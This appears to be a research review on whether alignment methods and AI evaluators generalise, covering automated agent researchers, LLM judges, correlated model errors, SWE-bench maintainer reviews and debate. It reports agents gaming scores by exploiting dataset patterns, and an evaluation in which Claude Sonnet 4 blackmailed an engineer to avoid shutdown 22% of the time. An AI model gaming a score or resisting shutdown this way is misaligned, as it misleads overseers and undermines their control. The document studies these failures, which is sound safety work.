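Some methods also gamed the score by exploiting patterns in the data that had little to do with the problem under study. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Out-of-distribution tests alone would not have caught them, because on mathematics and code, ideas that exploited dataset patterns also did well on the out-of-distribution questions. This was probably because the researchers had prepared both sets of questions in similar ways, so the same patterns appeared in both. A test set can be harder, or come from another competition, and still contain the patterns that a method exploits.

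Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat data and kept mathematics and code for testing transfer because the agents tended to find such patterns. An idea developed on chat preferences was never fitted to the mathematics data, so its success on mathematics can't come from exploiting a quirk of that data. For future work, they recommend searching across several domains and then testing the results on entirely new datasets.

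### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tested one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account by Wen and colleagues, it was a different method, which scored a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

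The method tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings of the question and showing the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers each reply. It then estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each pair, based on clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the two models agree. It combines these estimates with the strong model's preferences to produce corrected labels. The student trains on these labels, and its predictions help correct them again in a second round.

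On Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The task was still to judge which chat replies are more helpful, so it was closer to the original task than mathematics or code were. But the model, dataset and training infrastructure all changed at once, so the effect of each can't be separated.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew. They had asked it to choose between A and B with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They didn't try letting the model reason before choosing. Their explanation is untested, but it fits the method, because weak preferences in the strong model would leave the corrected labels close to the teacher's originals. Running the method on Claude with the original public data, and on the Qwen models with the production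 data, could help narrow down the cause.

The size of the models may also affect which ideas the agents find. Reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on the small Qwen models, but Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on more capable models. A search on small models could therefore discard methods that would work on large ones.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used several benchmarks during the search, as Wen and colleagues had recommended. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one alignment failure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) or prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing). The agents wrote programs that trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes,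 and they received its scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. This has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model in place of the teacher. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

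Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. Some of these were further from the search benchmarks than others:

| Alignment failure | Gap closed on search benchmarks | Held-out benchmark | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a benchmark used in the search | Scenario |
| Deception | 82% | A different benchmark, with new incentives to deceive | Dataset |
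| Prompt injection | 79% | Attacks on an agent that uses tools | Dataset and format |

For all ten failures, the top method from the search beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is a weak test, because a method can pass it while losing most of its original gain. The held-out benchmarks also had to involve the same mechanism as those in the search, which for deception was lying under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, which a fix for lying under pressure might not affect.

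Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a single held-out benchmark can be misleading. One team worked on prompt injection and had only one benchmark to optimize. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others, so the fix seemed specific to the benchmark it came from. Yet it closed 69.4% on the tool-using benchmark, the official held-out test for this failure. Researchers who looked only at that test would have concluded that the method generalized well. In the same experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), three teams each optimized a different benchmark, and the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero for all three.

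The researchers chose methods for two more tests by taking the leading methods from each search and picking the one with the best held-out score. This made the held-out benchmark part of the selection, so they needed another test that had not been used to select methods. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge scores the tested model's worst behaviour. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

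They also used the selected methods to train models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted. Some of these tests also changed the model family. The largest increase in size, in the test for power seeking, was from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. As in the mathematics and code tests, only the method transferred, and each larger model still had to be trained with it.

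Higher scores in the search didn't always mean better behaviour in the audit. For deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where 10 is worst. A method near the middle of the ranking lowered the score to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too few to establish that the benefit in the audit levels off as search scores rise. If it does, much of the later progress in the search was specific to the benchmarks.

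The methods also had side effects that the study's safeguards could miss. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores for general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. But with a few hundred questions per test, a fall usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the paper, describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, where the first version had "preserving".

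In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in a more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap using around 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

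In this experiment, the agent searched for a solution directly on the large model, so the result supports the search procedure and not the transfer of any particular fix. In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, researchers applied an idea from small models to a large one. The agent was also optimizing its Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The 65% has the same status as the 0.97 on chat data had before anyone tried the method on mathematics or code.

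### Training near the evaluation

Training a model on material that resembles an evaluation can improve its score much more than its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why* while trying to reduce what they call agentic misalignment. Their evaluations put a model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

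The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that rejected the unethical option. This reduced the rate on the evaluations only to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. But training on these scenarios did not reduce misalignment in held-out automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour.

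Kutasov and colleagues then tried training data that was much less like the evaluations. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had nothing to gain and no action to take. About 3 million tokens of this data improved the evaluation score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the evaluations had. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit.

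Two models with the same evaluation score can therefore behave differently elsewhere, depending on how closely their training resembled the evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues call training a model on data that closely resembles an evaluation risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. They think such training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak, where the evaluation covers most of what the developers care about.

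A company that reports a low rate of blackmail should therefore say what the model trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.

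### A judge tested on three outside benchmarks

OS-Shepherd is a frozen verification method that transferred to new datasets. Sun and colleagues released it in July 2026 as a cheap judge of computer-using agents. The 27 judges they had tested all tended to accept failed runs, especially when the agent ended by saying it had finished. To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models on nearly 100,000 judgements, keeping only runs on which several strong judges agreed. They then trained each model further on cases it sometimes got wrong, most of which were failed runs that looked successful.

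On the researchers' own benchmark, training changed the balance of errors in the smaller model, which has 9 billion parameters:

| Model | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 0.79 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.86 |

Sun and colleagues next applied the trained judges to three benchmarks from other groups: OSWorld for desktop software, AndroidWorld for phones and WebArena for websites. The training data included no tasks or runs from these benchmarks. Each benchmark uses its own human-written programs to check whether a task is complete. The OS-Shepherd models agreed with those programs more often than any other open-weight judge did on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and about as often as the leading commercial models did on WebArena.

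The improvement that transferred was mainly in catching failures. On the outside benchmarks, training made the judges stricter but left balanced accuracy roughly flat, because they also rejected some successful runs. Greater strictness can still raise plain accuracy. For example, suppose 75 of 100 runs failed. A lenient judge that accepts every success and catches 60% of failures is right 70 times, fewer than the 75 it would get right by rejecting every run. A stricter judge that correctly identifies 80% of successes and 80% of failures is right 80 times. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The stricter judge may still be much more useful for training agents, since accepting a failed run rewards the agent for failing.

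This tested the judges on new datasets but not on a new kind of task, because the training data already included desktop, phone and web tasks and the judge's job was the same throughout. Even so, performance varied more between platforms than between judges. The best judges agreed with the checking programs close to 90% of the time on phones and came within about six points of 90% on websites, but fell well short on desktop software. On OSWorld, the accuracy of eight judges taken together fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, partly because the last few screenshots often weren't enough to confirm that the whole task was complete.

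The labelling method changed along with the tasks. Human annotators labelled the runs in the researchers' own benchmark, while the outside benchmarks used programs that sometimes make mistakes. Sun and colleagues think the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than these agreement rates, so part of the shortfall on desktop software may come from the programs' errors.

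## Transfer across evaluators

When Sun and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd on outside benchmarks, the tasks and the source of the labels changed together. Researchers can isolate the effect of the evaluator by rescoring the same outputs with a different one, such as a second panel of people, another LLM judge or a set of automated tests.

If an editor and a crowdworker score the same 100 summaries differently, one of them may have been careless or mistaken, or they may be scoring different properties, such as accuracy and readability. Researchers need to know whether the evaluators agree, whether they measure the same property, and whether either is right. Close agreement doesn't settle the other two questions, since two evaluators who both reward length will agree but may both be wrong about quality.

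Reliability helps with the second question. Random errors lower the correlation between two evaluators even when they measure the same property. Psychologists allow for this by dividing the correlation by the highest value that the evaluators' reliabilities permit:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two evaluators correlate at 0.4 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.8, so they measure much the same property with a lot of noise. If each has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is only 0.44, and noise can't explain most of their disagreement. The corrected correlation doesn't show whether either evaluator is right.

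### One judge and two human panels

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, one per article from each of 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares the model Qwen2.5 32B's ratings of the same summaries with the experts' average and the crowdworkers' average.

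| Property | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Using the same judge scores, a researcher would conclude that the judge tracks human opinion fairly well if they had only the experts' ratings, but that it is useless if they had only the crowd's.

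A better judge would probably still have agreed less with the crowd than with the experts. Narayanan tested six versions of Qwen2.5, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

Noise can't explain the gap either, because the crowdworkers agreed well with one another. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. The two averages correlated at only 0.04, or 0.05 after the correction. Both panels would have passed a separate reliability check, although they were measuring almost entirely different things.

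SummEval had already reported that the two panels' averages were almost uncorrelated, and it relied on the experts. Most datasets would not reveal such a problem. Narayanan examined 13 resources used to validate judges, and only SummEval made it possible to compare rater pools item by item. Several of the others had only one pool of raters or didn't publish each pool's ratings separately.

### What each panel responded to

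Narayanan calculated what share of the variance in each evaluator's ratings came from differences between systems and what share came from differences between articles, to find out what the panels were measuring. Group averages differ by chance, so even with random ratings these shares would be about 0.009 for the 16 systems and 0.062 for the 100 articles.

| Evaluator | Share of variance between systems | Share of variance between articles |
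|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| LLM judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.01 | 0.11 to 0.16 |

The crowd's ratings varied with the article being summarized, but not detectably with the system that wrote the summary. This could happen if, for example, readers gave higher marks to every summary of an interesting story. The ratings were consistent, but they can't help rank summarization systems, which is the benchmark's purpose.

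The experts and the judge can distinguish between systems and still be wrong. An evaluator that preferred long summaries would also distinguish between systems, because some systems write longer summaries than others. The judge's scores depended partly on length, but adjusting for length lowered the average share of variance between systems only from 0.395 to 0.369.

The panels also followed different procedures. Both received the same instructions, but the crowdworkers rated the summaries once, without seeing anyone else's scores, while the experts rated them twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round. In the first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowdworkers. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in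 the second round.

Because expertise and procedure changed together, the study can't show which caused the gap. A crossed design, in which experts and crowdworkers each follow both procedures, could separate the two effects. Narayanan warns against treating the result as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work, since SummEval screened its crowdworkers and paid them an average of $12 an hour.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn et al., 2026) provides some evidence that the result isn't specific to Qwen2.5. The study had 17 judges from several developers rate the same summaries, and used a statistical model to separate each summary's quality from the strictness of its raters. For the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation with human estimates of quality was 0.41 when the estimates used all eight people's ratings and 0.69 when they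 used only the experts' ratings. This extends the finding to other models but not to other data. Narayanan points to a precedent in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently, though they too had followed different procedures.

Even evaluators who agree on average may have trouble with different items. Cong and colleagues counted an item as hard for a group if its ratings were further than usual from what their model predicted. By this definition, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the LLM judges and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. An item's difficulty for the experts barely predicted its difficulty for the larger judges (correlation 0.09). A company therefore can't assume that an LLM judge will reliably rate the cases its staff find easy.

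### Agreement among LLM judges

Many developers treat agreement among several LLM judges as a sign that their scores are trustworthy. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 42 judges on two sets of questions and answers in Indic languages. The main comparison with people used five of the judges, which rated 1,182 answers in eight languages. Three people had independently rated the same answers, so the researchers could calculate the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

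| Property rated | Judge with judge | Judge with human | Human with human | Judge–human as a share of human–human | Corrected judge–human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% | 0.83 |

The last column applies the correction for reliability, using agreement between two judges as the reliability of one judge and agreement between two people as the reliability of one person.

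Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two properties as subjective. On these, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. If they had agreed only because they were measuring what people measure, a judge's scores and a person's should have correlated at about 0.36. The actual correlations were 0.21 for linguistic acceptability and 0.24 for hallucinations. The judges' scores must therefore have shared some influence that people's scores didn't. The study analysed only the scores, so it can't identify that influence.

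Task quality depends on whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check. Evaluators who check carefully should reach the same verdict, so their agreement is better evidence that they are right than it would be for a property they can't check. Judges' ratings were much closer to people's on task quality than on the other properties, although judges still agreed with one another more than with people. Task quality was the only checkable property in the study, so something else about it may explain the closer match.

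The gap also varied by language. The correlation between two judges exceeded the correlation between a judge and a person by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. A developer who tested only Telugu might have concluded that agreement among judges was a good substitute for agreement with people.

In the other dataset, judges chose the better of two answers to medical questions. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. But the dataset merges its human ratings, so nobody can calculate how well the people agreed with one another. If they often disagreed about which answer was better, even a perfect judge would have had low agreement with them.

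Judges did much better in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), where they and three experts compared 1,994 answers with a reference answer for each question. The experts' average agreement with one another was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 54 judges, 27 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or slightly better. The shared reference answers left less room for different ideas of quality, but if a reference answer was wrong, the judges and the experts could agree on the wrong verdict.

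### Using the same reference for judges and people

Researchers often report how well a judge agrees with the average of several people. This average is less noisy than any one person's ratings, so the correlation is higher. If *k* people rate equally well and any two of them correlate at *r*, then

correlation with the average = correlation with one person × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

For task quality, the average judge correlated at 0.418 with one person, and any two of the three people correlated at 0.474. The formula gives 0.418 × √(3 / 1.948), or 0.519, for the judge's correlation with the average of all three people, which is the figure Mukherjee and colleagues measured. The 0.519 compares the judge with an average, while the 0.474 compares one person with another, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge agrees with people better than they agree with one another.

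Comparing each person with an average that includes their own ratings creates the opposite error, making the judge look far worse than it is. By the same reasoning, a person would correlate at about 0.81 with the average of all three raters.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid both errors by holding out one rater and comparing both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. On task quality, the correlation is about 0.49 for the judge and 0.55 for the held-out person. When the judge and each person are compared with individual raters instead, the correlations are 0.418 and 0.474. With both methods, the judge's correlation is about 88% of the human one.

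Averaging several judges also reduces noise. On task quality, the average of any two judges typically did better than the held-out person. On the two subjective properties, even the average of all five judges did worse than the person. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar judges would match the person, assuming that the gain from each added judge keeps shrinking by a constant proportion.

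The formula above also applies to averages of judges, and it gives a less pessimistic answer for hallucinations, where about eight judges with the same correlations as these five would match one person. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation approaches 0.207 / √0.356, or 0.347, as the number of judges grows, which is just short of the 0.357 between two people. These comparisons favour the judges because they set a panel of judges against one person, and a panel of people would also do better than one person.

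### Errors that models share

If a judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is checking, it will accept some wrong answers because it would have given them itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so their measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

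CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 3%, for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model assigned to each option.

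Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Accuracy explained part of this, but after controlling for it, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B got 51% correct and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

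Excluding a judge's own family from the models it marks therefore doesn't remove all of the bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a related pattern when it used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the marking model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option 12 times, so the weaker model gets credit for 72 answers, although only 60 are right. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all 80 that the marking model got right. On the ten questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option six times, so the stronger model gets credit for 86 answers instead of 90. Its measured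 lead over the weaker model is 14 points, although its true lead is 30.

The assumption that models share 60% of their wrong answers is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this average among 71 models on a set of four-option questions, where random choices between the wrong options would match a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a higher rate, 87%.

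Some of these matches are not evidence that the models reason alike. A question may have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others, and people answering independently might choose it too. The answer key may also be wrong and the models' shared answer right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible explanation for confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared. Its test used only 46 questions, so it is weak evidence about how common such answers are.

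In a comparison of 130 models available by early 2025, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. If the trend continues, LLM judges will become less independent as the models they check become harder for people to assess. But the study used multiple-choice questions and couldn't establish why the mistakes were converging.

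### Why more judges may not help

Choosing a judge from another model family seems an obvious way to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit can be small. Suppose two evaluators wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The share of false claims that both accept is

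*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A more accurate evaluator can be a better choice than a more independent one. Suppose two evaluators each accept 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36. Together, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but having each evaluator accept only 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%.

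Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, using probes that classified claims as true or false from the models' activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

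Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help, as the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges.

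Some of these errors may be legitimate disagreements, because people were divided on many of the items. But human panels seem more independent. The same study estimated that ten people were equivalent to four to six independent raters. It had to draw labels at random from all the annotators to make this estimate, because the dataset doesn't record who gave which label.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Without an answer key, though, it is hard to tell which model is best.

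Averaging the scores of a panel of evaluators makes them more consistent but doesn't remove a bias that the evaluators share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. If the rest of their errors are independent, averaging reduces those errors to 29% of one evaluator's. But it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, which leaves the panel almost as biased as a single evaluator.

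Researchers can't detect such a bias from the scores alone, as with the shared preference for longer requests in Kishore's simulation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that finding such an error requires either further assumptions or an external anchor, meaning evidence from outside the panel. Human labels can serve as an anchor if they measure the right property, but the SummEval panels show that researchers can't assume they do.

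Logic can sometimes serve as an anchor too. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two models accept both, they therefore share an error.

In the models' text outputs, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent and so looks like a correct answer. A low count of contradictions therefore doesn't show that the judgements are correct. Many judgements, such as whether a summary is fluent, also have no logical opposite to test.

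### Automated tests and software maintainers

Automated tests avoid many of these problems because they run a program and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified uses them to evaluate AI agents on real problems reported in open-source software. An agent writes a change to the code, which passes if the project's tests succeed. The maintainers who run the project apply a wider standard when they decide whether to accept, or "merge", a change.

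In a comparison published in March 2026, researchers recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 reported problems. For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, and the researchers assumed the maintainers would have rejected the rest. The assumption seems reasonable because, in a small check of 27 problems, the tests rejected a valid change for only one problem.

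The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. To measure how strict and consistent the maintainers were, the researchers also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. All of these passed the tests, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

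After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The researchers' standard error for the gap leaves out uncertainty about the 68%, which has its own standard error of about 7 points because it is based on only 47 human-written changes. If the true acceptance rate for such changes were 61%, the gap would be about 20 points, and if it were 75%, about 27. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the researchers' standard error implies, but there is little doubt that the gap exists.

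The main reason maintainers gave for each rejection helps separate two explanations for the gap. They rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code. If the maintainers were right, the tests had missed a fault in the software's behavior, which is what tests are supposed to check. They rejected other changes for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. Such a change can still work correctly, so the test result can be right even when a maintainer rejects the change.

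Part of the gap therefore arises because the tests measure whether a change makes the software behave as specified, while the maintainers judge whether it belongs in a project that people will have to maintain for years. A user who needs a script to run once may care mainly about the first, but a company adding code to its main product should care about both.

The choice of evaluator can also affect how much progress a new model seems to represent. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but many of the additional changes had poor code quality, so its acceptance rate hardly improved. The ranking of models may change too. The researchers estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model would succeed half the time. The estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were 39 and 35 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but two and four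 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. These estimates are rough, because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length and the researchers had to extrapolate.

The gap doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The adjustment for the human-written changes doesn't remove this difference, since the projects had accepted those changes under their normal process. Better instructions about a project's standards might also have prevented many of the rejections.

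The review was also somewhat artificial because the maintainers worked on old versions of the software without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human-written changes. The three projects contain only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, although the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full benchmark.

The researchers are less confident about how the gap changes over time. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

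## Changing task, model and judge together

Most of the tests described so far changed one part of the setting, or changed several parts and left the cause of any difference unclear. Testing one change at a time makes causes easier to find, but it can miss interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. For example, a method can pass with a new judge and with a new task, but fail when both are new. Debate is a useful case because researchers have tested it since 2022 with many combinations of tasks, debaters, judges and rules.

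### A failure that single changes miss

Suppose researchers measure how many percentage points debate adds to a judge's accuracy in four settings:

| | Questions about stories | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 10 | 8 |
| Weak judge | 9 | −5 |

Starting from the strong judge and stories, switching to the weak judge costs 1 point and switching to code costs 2. If these losses simply added up, debate would still help the weak judge by 7 points on code. It lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 instead, so the interaction is −12 points:

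interaction = −5 − 9 − 8 + 10 = −12

This could happen if judges need to be able to check the debaters' claims. Even a weak judge can compare a claim about a story with a quotation from it, and a strong judge can work through code step by step. A weak judge reading a debate about code can't check the claims, so it picks whichever debater sounds more confident.

Changing one thing at a time from a single starting point tests only a small share of the possible combinations. With five models, five domains and five judges, it tests 13 of 125. The variance formula given earlier includes interactions in its remainder, but the remainder can't show which combination will fail.

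Interactions are also hard to measure. If each of the four gains above has a standard error of 3 points, the interaction has a standard error of 6, because it combines the errors of all four. An interaction of −12 would then be only two standard errors from zero. Measuring it as precisely as a single gain would take four times as much data in each setting.

### Debate experiments from 2022 to 2024

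Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The first experiments with realistic questions used long science fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and pick excerpts from the story as evidence. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They did better with the excerpts than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not help further.

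The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong ones. A follow-up later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. It also used the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. When the judges had only a mild incentive to abstain if unsure, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. These differences were not significant.

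In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read. The debaters, most of whom had experience of competitive debating, could show them only short quotations from it. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

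The earlier experiments found no benefit from debate, and the new one found a benefit of 10 points. But the judge's access to the story, the debaters' skill, the format and the baseline had all changed, so comparing the studies can't show which change mattered. A comparison within the new study is more informative. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the judges did no better with debate than with consultancy, so the benefit of debate depended on who was debating. This comparison was also imperfect, because the researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through collecting their data.

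Michael and colleagues suggest that greater skill helps debate and harms consultancy. In 46% of judges' mistakes after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of judges' mistakes after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more effectively.

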